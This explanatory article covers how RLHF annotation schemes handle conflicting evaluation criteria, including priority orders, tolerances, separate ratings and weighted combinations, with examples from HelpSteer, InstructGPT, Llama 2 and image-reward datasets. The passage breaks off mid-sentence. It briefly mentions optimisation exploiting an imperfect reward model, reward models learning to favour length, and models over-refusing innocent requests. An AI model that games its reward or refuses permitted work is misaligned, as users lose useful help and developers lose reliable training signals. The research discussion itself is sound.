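# Collecting human preference labels when evaluation criteria conflict

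## What annotators are asked to do, and when criteria conflict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains generative AI models, which produce text, images or video, on people's judgements of their outputs. Annotators, usually paid contractors, read a request and one or more outputs, then record which output is better or how good each one is. These records are called preference labels. To produce one, an annotator has to consider several criteria at once: whether the output does what the request asked, is correct, is safe and reads well. When one output is better on one criterion and worse on another, the label depends on the annotation scheme, meaning the instructions, scales and questions used to record a person's view of the outputs as data.

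*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the forerunner of ChatGPT, includes the instructions OpenAI gave its labelers. OpenAI asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but warned labelers that they might have to trade off these criteria and that the right trade-off would depend on the task.

### How labels train a model

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer requests by imitating example answers. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to requests. Finally, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores those answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers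 more likely.

Developers need a reward model to predict what the annotators would have said, because the last step can run through thousands or even millions of batches of outputs, far more than any workforce could read. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end that turns its internal representation of the text into a number.

In symbols, the developers look for the model π that maximises

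E[s(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is an output that π produces in reply, s(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over requests and outputs. π₀ is the language model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to outputs have moved from those of π₀, and the number β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The reward model is only an approximation, so without the penalty the algorithm tends to find outputs that score highly but that no annotator would like.

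A simpler way to use the score is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. All these methods rely on the annotators' labels and not on the written guidelines, so a rule for trade-offs affects the finished model only to the extent that the labels reflect it.

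### Choices, grades and ratings

The simplest label is a pairwise choice, in which the annotator sees two outputs for the same request and picks one. A graded preference also records how much better the chosen output is, for instance slightly better, better or much better. According to Lambert, most developers discard the grade and train only on the choice. The chosen output only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

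A rating instead scores a single output, usually on a Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert. The scale has a few ordered steps, typically five, from very poor to excellent. An annotator can rate the output as a whole or rate it separately on each criterion. The distance from 2 to 3 may not equal the distance from 4 to 5, although anyone who averages ratings assumes it does. Some people, including Lambert, also call graded comparisons Likert scales. In these, a 1 means that the first output is much better and a 5 means that the second one is.

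Every annotation format has a weakness. *SoliReward* (2025), which deals with reward models for video generators, points out that a pairwise choice forces annotators to pick arbitrarily when two clips are about equally good. Likert ratings are noisy when a clip falls between two whole numbers, because annotators have to choose one. Annotators agree more when they answer checklists of yes-or-no questions, with about 89% agreement in one earlier system, but the resulting scores are coarse. Some developers collect more than one kind of label. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, annotators gave ratings on five criteria and then made a graded choice, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

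### Two kinds of reward model

Choices and ratings call for different training. For choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for the results of paired comparisons. It supposes that every output has a hidden strength and that the stronger output usually, but not always, wins:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(s(x, y₁)) / [exp(s(x, y₁)) + exp(s(x, y₂))] = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))

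P is the probability that an annotator prefers output y₁ to output y₂, both written for the request x. The two values of s are the reward model's scores, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88.

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly. With y⁺ for the output that the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the one that the annotator rejected, the loss on a pair is

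L = −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.13 when the reward model puts the preferred output two points ahead, 0.69 when it puts the two level, and 2.13 when it has them the wrong way round by two points. The training algorithm changes the reward model's parameters to bring down the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred outputs up and those of rejected outputs down. A developer who wants to keep the grades can subtract a margin inside the brackets, so that "much better" demands a wider lead. Meta did this for its Llama 2 model and, Lambert reports, dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

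A regression reward model learns the ratings themselves. It returns one number for each criterion, and its loss is the mean squared error:

L = (1/K) · Σₖ (ŝₖ(x, y) − tₖ)²

K is the number of criteria, Σₖ means a sum over all of them, ŝₖ(x, y) is the model's predicted rating on criterion k, and tₖ is the annotators' rating, averaged if there were several annotators. Suppose the annotators gave an output 4, 3 and 5, and the model predicts 4, 3.5 and 4. The errors are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the loss is (0 + 0.25 + 1) / 3, or about 0.42.

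The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same request, so adding ten points to every answer to one request leaves it unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* (2024) that a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one request may therefore be no better than a 2 on another. Regression scores can be compared across requests because they stay on the scale that the annotators used.

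When criteria conflict, the more important difference between pairwise choices and separate ratings is how much the label records about each criterion. A pairwise label records only which output won, so the reward model gets no information about which criterion decided it. With separate ratings, the model can learn every criterion, but reinforcement learning needs a single number, so somebody still has to combine the predictions. The simplest way is to multiply the score on each criterion by a weight and add up the results. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this weighted sum as a standard form.

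### Conflict pairs

Suppose an annotator rates two responses to the same request on three criteria, from 1 to 5.

| | Instruction following | Correctness | Clarity | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Response B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |

Suppose an annotator is comparing two responses that both do what the request asked. Response A is slightly more accurate but hard to follow, while response B reads very well but contains a small error. The annotator has to decide which one to label "better".

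Under a priority (lexicographic) order, the first criterion decides, and a lower one counts only when all those above it are tied. In the table's order, the two responses tie on instruction following and A wins on correctness, so B's three-point lead on clarity doesn't count. On the plain average, B wins by 4.0 to 3.33.

B also wins if the priority order has a tolerance, meaning that small enough differences count as ties. With a tolerance of one point, correctness is a tie and B wins on clarity. So the label depends on whether one step on a five-point scale is a real difference or noise, which an annotator may not be able to know.

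A weighted sum can go either way. Write w₂ for the weight of correctness and w₃ for the weight of clarity. The weight of instruction following cancels, since the two responses are level there, and A's lead over B is

w₂ · (4 − 3) + w₃ · (2 − 5) = w₂ − 3w₃

Response A wins only if correctness has more than three times the weight of clarity. The labels can therefore differ even when everyone agrees on all six ratings, because they also depend on the weights.

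If we replace A with a response C that scores (4, 4, 5), C is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on correctness. C therefore wins under a strict priority ranking, whatever the order of the criteria, and on the average. It also wins under any weighted sum that gives correctness a positive weight and no criterion a negative one. A one-point tolerance makes the pair a tie, but none of these rules favors B, and an annotator who accepts the ratings has no reason to choose B either. A developer who compared annotation schemes only on pairs like C and B would never see two schemes produce opposite winners.

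Outputs A and B form a conflict pair because each is better than the other on at least one criterion. Two schemes can produce opposite labels from the same judgments of the outputs only on a conflict pair, so only these pairs test a scheme's rule for trade-offs.

In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the response pairs with conflicting criteria in two public datasets. In HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, 11.86% of pairs conflicted on three criteria, 15.89% on four and 17.94% on all five. Some of these conflicts may be artefacts, because two of the five criteria are complexity and verbosity, and more of either is not clearly better. In BeaverTails, which has labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, 53.83% of pairs conflicted.

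*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports higher counts for HelpSteer, between 58% and 80%. This is partly because its algorithm selects the labels expected to change the model most, which favours conflict pairs. The labels also came from reward models, whose decimal scores hardly ever tie, while people using a five-point scale often give two outputs the same mark.

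Two criteria can rank a pair of outputs differently and still be compatible. In one summarisation experiment in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), two reward models ranked roughly half of the response pairs in opposite orders. Yet a model trained on both gave nearly identical responses whatever the weights, presumably because a good summary can satisfy both. On dialogue, the reward models' rankings conflicted systematically, and improving one objective usually worsened the other. The choice of rule should matter most in tasks like dialogue.

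The evidence is mixed on whether discarding conflict pairs helps. Li and colleagues used DPO on equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. As the share rose, results fell on every objective, and at 90% one of their two methods left the model close to where it had started. On a conflict pair, the objectives pull the model in opposite directions, so the updates partly cancel. Vu and colleagues, however, found that average reward dropped in all nine combinations of model and dataset when they excluded conflict pairs and used the same labelling budget on other pairs.

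The training method probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since Vu and colleagues used one designed for objectives that conflict. They also used reward models for both labelling and grading, so the result may not carry over to noisier human labels. But Li and colleagues do not recommend discarding conflicting pairs either. Doing so would remove more than half of BeaverTails, and the models they trained with fewer conflicts covered a narrower range of trade-offs. Most schemes will have to label these pairs somehow.

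### Three positions and four questions

There are three main ways to handle conflicts between criteria. The people who write the guidelines can rank the criteria in advance and have annotators apply the ranking. Annotators can instead score each criterion separately and leave the weighing to whoever uses the data. Or they can weigh the criteria themselves and give one overall rating or choice.

Supporters of different labelling formats disagree over four questions. The first is whether a reward model that returns a single number can reproduce a priority order. The second is whether annotators do what the format asks or let a general impression of the output influence every mark. The third is whether the format affects the resulting reward model when the outputs are the same and the labelling is equally careful. The fourth is who should settle a conflict between criteria: the guideline writers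 before labelling starts, the annotators while they work, or the developers afterwards.

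## The case for a fixed order of priority

To state a fixed order of priority exactly, number the criteria from 1, the most important, to K, and write tₖ(y) for the rating of output y on criterion k. Output y beats output z if, for some criterion k,

tₖ(y) > tₖ(z), and tⱼ(y) = tⱼ(z) for every j < k

The name "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which sort words the same way: the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

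A strict priority order is transitive, meaning that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. The highest criterion on which the three outputs are not all level decides between x and z. On that criterion, x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, and since the three are not all level, x must be better than z. Annotators who apply the rule correctly can therefore always rank a set of outputs from best to worst.

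### Why fix the order in advance

Two annotators can label a pair differently because they rate the responses differently, or because they give the same ratings but weigh the criteria differently. In the earlier example, an annotator who gives correctness four times the weight of clarity prefers the more accurate response A, and one who gives it twice the weight prefers the clearer response B. If the guidelines put correctness above clarity, both have to choose A.

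With a fixed order of priority, two annotators who see the same facts should give the same label. If they don't, a reviewer knows that at least one of them misread a response or misapplied the order, and can find the error by looking for the first criterion on which the responses differ. Without a fixed order, the disagreement could be a mistake or a difference in values, and the labels alone don't show which.

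The other argument for a fixed order is accountability. An identifiable author decides once, in writing, how much clarity is worth a factual error, so critics can object to the decision and the developer can change it. Without a fixed order, that decision may be left to the annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports using more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. If each of them weighed the criteria privately, the data would reflect an average of their trade-offs, which nobody chose.

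Both arguments concern disagreement about how to weigh the criteria. A priority order doesn't resolve disagreement about the facts, and can even make it worse. If one annotator notices a small error in response B and another misses it, they will give opposite labels, because the criterion they disagree on decides the whole comparison. The rule should work best when annotators can check the top criterion.

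### NVIDIA's ranking guidelines

The guidelines for the graded choices in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset are a detailed public example. Annotators could mark both responses as invalid, but Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to make them look harder at small differences. The annotators were to apply four criteria in this order:

| Priority | Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
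| 1 | Instruction following | Every request in the prompt, with core instructions weighing more |
| 2 | Correctness | Accuracy and completeness, pushing back on false premises, admitting uncertainty |
| 3 | Formatting | Suitable layout that the user did not ask for, such as an itinerary split by day |
| 4 | Clarity | Good writing and explanation, without irrelevant extras |

When criteria conflict, the trade-off should favour the higher-ranked one. Much then depends on how the author separates the criteria. For example, if the user asked for a table and the response has none, the omission is a failure of instruction following, which ranks first. If the user didn't ask for a table but one would have helped, the omission is a formatting problem, which ranks third.

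Annotators also still have to weigh considerations within a single criterion. One example in the guidelines is a request for a five-day itinerary in Portugal focused on surfing. Suppose one response covers five days but includes little surfing, and another includes plenty of surfing but covers only four days. Both fail on instruction following, and annotators have to decide for themselves whether the length or the surfing was more central to the request.

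The rules for the strength of a preference partly follow the order. If the responses differ on either of the top two criteria, instruction following and correctness, the annotator must choose at least "better". The label should be "much better" if only one response is correct or only one follows all the instructions. Annotators use "slightly better" for minor differences in formatting and clarity. If the responses are equal on every criterion, the shorter one is slightly better.

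But an annotator can also choose "much better" for a major difference in readability and formatting, which are at the bottom of the list, while a response that follows some of the instructions is only "better" than one that follows none. A large gap on a low criterion can therefore get a stronger label than a gap on the highest one. The most natural reading is that the order decides which response is preferred and the grade shows how far apart the two are. That is coherent, but it means the grades do not follow a priority order, which matters to a developer who uses them in training.

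The wording leaves some doubt even about which response should win. Annotators may choose "better" for a clearer or better formatted answer if both answers follow instructions and are correct, but the line about major differences in readability has no such condition. An annotator could read that line as allowing them to rate B much better, although the general rule on trade-offs favours A. The paper's four worked examples do not resolve this, because none is a clear conflict pair. In one, the winning list uses lower-case letters as the user asked, while the losing list uses capitals, contains false claims about respiration and reads badly, so an annotator would reach the same verdict under any sensible scheme.

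Even with a written order, NVIDIA's annotators often disagreed. Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, which Wang and colleagues describe as moderate, on a weighted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. Agreement rose to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged to no preference. The raw figure is weak evidence against priority orders, because it covers the strength of the preference as well as its direction and nobody labelled the same pairs without the order. Still, writing an order down is not enough to make labels uniform. The annotators may have rated the responses differently or not applied the rule.

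For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept a ranked list but changed its first entry to an overall helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, which is supposed to agree with the preference and determine its strength. Ratings up to one point apart go with "slightly better", one or two points apart with "better", and two or more points apart with "much better". Correctness and completeness come second and now include instruction following. Coherence and clarity, which include formatting, come third. Length and complexity should normally serve only to break ties.

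As under the old rules, a missing table counts as a failure to follow instructions if the user asked for one, and a major difference in readability can justify "much better". In that case, the annotator's overall ratings should now differ by at least two points, so that the label matches a judgement about the whole response. "Slightly better" no longer requires the responses to be equal on instruction following and correctness.

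Annotators also have to consider the impact of errors, not just count them. The guidelines give an example with two answers to the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The second gets both right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first answer, even though it has more errors, because the user mainly wanted to know who won.

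This is formally still a priority order, but its first entry, the overall rating, takes account of all the other criteria. Annotators have already weighed correctness against clarity before they reach the second entry. If an annotator rates response B as more helpful overall than response A, B ranks higher despite its error. The lower entries guide the annotator's thinking and separate responses with equal overall ratings. NVIDIA's newer guidelines are therefore closer to an overall judgement with written advice than to a strict order, and they leave much more of the trade-off to the annotator.

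### OpenAI's two orders

In 2022, OpenAI used one order of priority to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and the opposite order to evaluate it. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because OpenAI said this was what it really cared about. A helpful answer to a potentially harmful request could therefore be preferred during training but not in the evaluation.

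OpenAI used a different order in training for practical reasons. Putting harmlessness first would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI expected different applications to need different limits, and it worried that the model might start refusing innocent requests too. Leaving decisions about refusals for later was defensible, but the reward model learned from labels that followed the training order, not the one OpenAI preferred. Outsiders can see this mismatch because OpenAI wrote both orders down, which also supports the argument about accountability.

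The evaluation instructions, which OpenAI published, contain an exception. In most cases labelers should rate a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They should do the opposite if all of the following hold:

- the other output is much more helpful;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task is not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

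This exception is sensible, but it brings back much of the weighing that a priority order is supposed to remove. The instructions contain no numbers, so labelers have to decide what counts as "much" and "slightly", and two labelers who agree about both outputs can still disagree about the label. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which requires an overall judgement.

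A separate rule covered outputs that were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Labelers were to give the lower rank to the output more likely to harm the end user, and to mark a tie if the task did not make clear which output that was.

OpenAI also wrote separate instructions for a test of toxic language, in which the model had to continue the beginning of a sentence in a respectful and plausible way. Labelers were to put plausibility first until all the continuations were plausible, and then put toxicity first. The threshold was confusing because the instructions gave 2 as an example of a plausible score, but on their scale from 1 to 7, 1 meant not at all plausible and 4 meant somewhat plausible. The example probably came from an earlier scale that ended at 2. Labelers who took 2 as the threshold would have put toxicity first even among continuations that barely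 made sense.

### Priority orders for images

Instructions for text annotators usually rank instruction following near the top. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead put image quality first for a dataset of about 798,000 choices between images. Under their instructions, annotators should choose an image that has better aesthetic appeal and fidelity, or whose rival is badly distorted or blurred, even if the rival matches the prompt more closely. When the images are similar in appeal, annotators should consider how well each matches the prompt.

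The guidelines illustrate this with a request for a cat with two horns. One image shows a cat with elf ears instead of horns, and the other has repeated parts, a faulty structure and blurring. The cat with elf ears is ranked higher despite the missing horns. In another example, where the user requested a ginger-haired mouse mechanic, the images are close enough in quality that annotators choose the one that better matches the prompt.

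Putting aesthetics first weakens the argument that annotators who see the same facts should give the same label, because their tastes may still differ. Wu and colleagues encouraged annotators to use their personal preferences. Annotators agreed on 65.2% of comparisons between images from two versions of Stable Diffusion of similar quality, and on 93.1% of comparisons between the later version and GLIDE, a much weaker model. These figures cover all pairs, not only pairs where the criteria conflict, but they suggest that putting a subjective criterion first will not produce uniform labels when the images are close in quality.

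Read literally, the rule also lets a slightly prettier image beat one that matches the prompt far better. Zhan, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation*, reused the guidelines but changed the rule so that the better-looking image takes precedence if the other matches the prompt "only slightly better". This limit suits their project, in which a model rewrites users' prompts to produce more attractive images and could easily drift from what the user wanted. But the revised rule does not cover cases where the other image matches the prompt much better, so annotators have to settle those themselves.

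A more recent scheme again puts the prompt first. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) had 15 annotators compare images made from prompts that averaged more than 250 words. Annotators first checked whether an image contained the main subjects, setting and actions, and went on to details such as positions, style and mood only if it did. In one example, the prompt describes a child in an attic with a map spread over an old trunk, and the losing images do not show the map on the trunk. A fixed order helps most when, as here, two people can check the criterion without sharing any taste in art. Annotators could still declare a tie, and three senior experts reviewed the pairs on which the group was badly split.

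### The cost of ignoring small differences

The main objection to a strict priority order is that a trivial difference on the top criterion overrides a very large difference on a lower one. Suppose one response gives the correct date for a minor battle but is almost unreadable, while another is otherwise excellent but gets the date wrong by a day. If correctness comes first, the unreadable response wins, and the developer trains the model on a preference that few users share.

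The usual reply is to add a tolerance. Write εₖ for the largest difference on criterion k that still counts as a tie. Output y now beats output z if, for some criterion k,

tₖ(y) − tₖ(z) > εₖ, and |tⱼ(y) − tⱼ(z)| ≤ εⱼ for every j < k

If every ε is zero, this is the same as the strict order. A tolerance answers the objection and also keeps slight noise in the ratings from deciding the label.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analysed this kind of rule and called it a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who thinks intelligence matters far more than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the gap is more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Tversky credits essentially the same example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). The rule can produce circular choices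 even though it seems reasonable.

Three responses, P, Q and R, score 3, 2 and 1 for correctness and 1, 2 and 3 for clarity. A labeler compares correctness first and treats a difference of one point or less as a tie. Clarity breaks ties, and any difference in clarity counts.

| Pair | Correctness | Clarity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3 against 2, a tie | 1 against 2 | Q |
| Q and R | 2 against 1, a tie | 2 against 3 | R |
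| P and R | 3 against 1, P wins | not needed | P |

Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. Whichever response a developer picks as best, the rule ranks another above it. The tolerance causes this cycle because it makes ties non-transitive. P and Q count as equally correct, and so do Q and R, but P and R do not. The strict order ranks P first, Q second and R third.

Any exception for slight differences carries the same risk of a cycle. Under OpenAI's rule, output B might be slightly less truthful than output A but much more helpful, and output C might differ from B in the same way. Labelers would prefer B to A and C to B, but the difference in truthfulness between A and C may be too large to count as slight, in which case they would prefer A to C. The revised image guidelines can also produce a cycle if annotators let a much better match to the prompt outweigh appearance.

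How often cycles occur depends on the outputs. If every score from 1 to 5 were equally likely and the two criteria were independent, about 1.2% of sets of three responses would form a cycle under this rule. The share would be higher if the more correct responses tended to be less clear. All three pairs in a cycle are conflict pairs, so cycles affect the cases the developer wrote the rule for.

The labeling format determines whether anyone notices the cycle. If annotators see one pair at a time, all three labels can enter the data, even though no reward model that gives each output a single score can reproduce them. OpenAI's labelers instead ranked between four and nine outputs at once for the training data. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so a labeler who ranked P, Q and R would have to break the rule on at least one pair. Different labelers might break it on different pairs, and their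 labels would then disagree even if they gave all the outputs the same ratings.

Tversky also tested whether people choose in this way without instructions. In one experiment, students chose between gambles in which a slightly higher prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. From 18 students, he selected eight whose first choices suggested intransitivity and tested them over five weeks. Six of the eight made intransitive choices, five of them to a statistically significant degree. They tended to go by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. When he explained transitivity to the students, they said they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive. Annotators who produce cycles may also be unaware of them.

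Later researchers doubt that such choices are common. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) ran four new studies and found that most people combine the attributes of their options, while very few show the intransitive pattern that a close relative of Tversky's rule predicts. These results concern how people choose when left to themselves, so they don't affect the example of P, Q and R, which follows from the rule by arithmetic. If these researchers are right, annotators who follow a tolerance exactly would produce cycles they would mostly have avoided on their own.

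Developers can avoid cycles by using a fixed cut-off instead of a tolerance. Suppose a response passes if it scores at least 2 on correctness, and clarity decides between responses that both pass or both fail. P and Q pass and R fails, so R comes last, and Q ranks above P because it is clearer. No cycle is possible, because if two responses are in the same group as a third, they are also in the same group as each other.

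*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar scheme for a system that answers search queries. Annotators first score each response separately against minimum requirements, including factual grounding, safety and format. They then compare the responses side by side and give an overall preference. This keeps the priority order for the requirements the developer considers non-negotiable and leaves the other trade-offs to the annotators.

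A cut-off has its own drawbacks. In the example, the one-point gap in correctness between Q and R determines the label, while the one-point gap between P and Q has no effect. If the ratings are noisy, a response near the cut-off may also pass or fail by chance.

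## The case for rating each criterion separately

Priority orders and cut-offs both resolve conflicts between criteria before a label is recorded. Annotators can instead rate every output on every criterion, which preserves the conflicts in the data. For example, they might give response A 4 for instruction following, 4 for correctness and 2 for clarity, and give response B 4, 3 and 5, without anyone yet having to decide which response is better.

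If annotators rate each criterion separately, a developer can later combine the ratings using a priority order, an average or any other rule that depends only on the ratings. Nobody can recover those ratings from a label that records only the winner.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) warn in *HelpSteer* that a reward model trained only on winners and losers can learn to reward length, because longer answers often win by containing more relevant detail. Separate ratings for correctness and verbosity distinguish that detail from padding, which win-or-lose labels cannot do.

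Developers can also change the weighting of the criteria later without paying for new labels. With separate ratings, OpenAI could have applied both of its priority orders for InstructGPT to the same data. It would still have had to retrain the language model after changing the order, which takes computing time but no new labels.

Rating each criterion separately should make each question easier to answer. An annotator who compares A and B overall has to judge correctness, judge clarity, and then decide how much extra clarity would make up for an error. Separate ratings remove the last step. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator can mark the first as more helpful and the second as less harmful without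 deciding which matters more.

The effect on workload is less clear. Wang and colleagues point out that the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. For small sets, though, rating can take more marks: four responses rated on five criteria need 20, but they form only six pairs. The saving for small sets is in reading, because an annotator reads each of the four responses once instead of reading two responses for each of six comparisons.

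### HelpSteer's five axes

For HelpSteer, NVIDIA had about 200 annotators in the United States score 37,120 responses individually, from 0 to 4 on each of five axes.

| Axis | What annotators rate | What a 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | It fully fits the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Freedom from mistakes and invention, and coverage of everything the instruction requires | It is accurate and leaves out nothing necessary |
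| Coherence | Consistency, ease of following, lack of repetition | It is perfectly clear and never contradicts itself |
| Complexity | Simple to sophisticated language | An expert in the field could have written it |
| Verbosity | Terse to wordy, given what the request calls for | It is particularly long or detailed |

The first axis, helpfulness, is an overall judgement. To rate response B's helpfulness, an annotator has to weigh its small error against its excellent writing. HelpSteer therefore collects an overall rating alongside the separate ones, and a developer who adds up all five axes counts correctness twice, once directly and once through helpfulness.

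Correctness also contains a trade-off, because it covers both truth and completeness. On the written scale, a response that is missing a little information but isn't misleading gets a 3, while one with minor invented details gets a 2. The scale therefore already penalizes a small falsehood more than a small omission.

Complexity and verbosity ratings describe a response but don't measure its quality. In one example for annotators, the task is to summarise a passage about blue light in two sentences. Two good summaries each get 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for verbosity, but one gets 3 for complexity and the other gets 2, a difference that doesn't make either one better. A third response copies the first sentence of the passage and gets 4 for coherence but 0 for helpfulness, so the example also teaches annotators to rate each criterion separately.

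Wang and colleagues used the ratings with SteerLM, a training method in which the language model learns to write answers that match ratings given along with the request. Users of the trained model can then request different ratings. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a much smaller effect, increasing the reading level from about grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. With this kind of model, users can change the trade-off between criteria without new labels or further training.

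They also trained models with one of the rating axes left out. Leaving out overall helpfulness raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.575, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a general test graded by GPT-4, from 7.54 to 7.17. Leaving out correctness lowered both scores and made the model's language more complex. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the concern that a single overall rating can hide some losses in accuracy.

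### A checklist with learned weights

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) splits up judgements of images and videos much further. Annotators picked graded options on 18 aspects of an image or 20 aspects of a video, and the researchers turned these options into about 60 yes-or-no questions. For sharpness, the options run from "very clear" to "completely blurry". The four questions are whether the image is very clear, clear, not blurry and not completely blurry, so an image of ordinary sharpness gets two yeses.

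The dataset contains 48,000 images, 33,000 videos and about five million answers. The agreement rate of about 89% overstates the task's reliability, because some questions have an obvious answer for nearly every image, and annotators would often agree on those by chance.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, learns to answer the questions. The score of an output is then a weighted count of the yeses:

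S(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · aᵢ(y)

Here aᵢ(y) is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no, and wᵢ is the weight of the question. To find the weights, Xu and colleagues used pairs for which people had given an overall preference, about 44,000 for images and 1,795 for videos. They fitted the formula

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ · [aᵢ(y₁) − aᵢ(y₂)])

This is the Bradley-Terry model using the checklist score. Xu and colleagues set negative weights to zero because they had worded every question so that a yes should count in the output's favour.

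Anyone can inspect the resulting weights. For images, matching the prompt has a weight of 2.354, and the next largest weight, for not being empty, is 0.583. The weights for the four safety questions add up to only 0.027, less than the 0.076 for bright colours. For videos, all four safety weights are zero, so being unsafe would not lower a video's score.

The likely reason is that few of the pairs differed in safety, so there was little data for estimating its weight. For videos, the correlation between the safety answers and people's preferences is exactly zero. A developer can see this problem in a list of weights and correct it, which would be much harder with a reward model that produces only one number. But learned weights also bring back the overall judgement, because they reproduce the trade-offs of the people whose choices are in the regression data.

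### Combining the ratings afterwards

Write sₖ(x, y) for the score of output y on criterion k, given by an annotator or predicted by a reward model, and S(x, y) for the combined score. A weighted sum is then

S(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ(x, y)

and the plain average is the case in which every weight is 1/K. A well-known example of averaging is UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset in which GPT-4, not people, rated four answers to each request on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The developers of the Zephyr chat model converted the ratings into pairs. They took the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Anyone who trains only on these pairs has lost the record of the conflict that the ratings contained.

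The weights need not be equal. The developer can choose them or, as with VisionReward, learn them from overall preferences. They can also depend on the request, so that wₖ becomes wₖ(x), as in ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024. Its developers trained it to predict 19 ratings, including HelpSteer's five. They then used preference pairs to train a small extra network that takes in the request and returns weights that add up to one.

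Suppose such a network weights instruction following, correctness and clarity at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for a question about a drug dose. Response A then scores 3.8 and response B 3.4. For a casual question about a film, the weights might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and B wins by 4.0 to 3.2. Under the first set of weights, even the largest possible lead on clarity, four points, could not make up for being one point behind on correctness. Correctness therefore has priority over clarity for that request, although nobody wrote a priority order.

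Meta brought priority back more openly when it trained Llama 2. Its annotators compared responses for helpfulness and for safety in separate stages with separate guidelines, and Meta trained one reward model on each kind of label. Both models return scores between 0 and 1. *Llama 2* (2023) combines them with a switch:

S(x, y) = s_safety(x, y), if x is a risky prompt or s_safety(x, y) < 0.15

S(x, y) = s_help(x, y), otherwise

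Meta tagged risky prompts in advance and judged responses to them on safety alone. For other prompts, it used a safety score of 0.15 as a cut-off. In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the unsafe responses it missed would be judged on helpfulness alone.

Under the switch, a response that passes the cut-off can still score lower than one that fails, so the switch is not quite a priority order. For example, a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 ranks below a response with a safety score of 0.14. The same problem arises with responses A and B if a developer copies the switch, applying a cut-off of 4 to correctness and using clarity as the other score. A passes and gets its clarity score of 2, which ranks it below B, which fails and gets its correctness score of 3. If failing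 the cut-off is meant to be decisive, the developer has to rank every passing response above every failing one, which puts A ahead of B.

Meta also gave safety priority when it filtered the labels. It excluded safety comparisons in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer responses anyway. Labels that seem to record only one criterion can therefore already reflect a decision about how to resolve conflicts between criteria.

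Dai and colleagues used a constraint instead. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose output c(x, y) is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The language model should then

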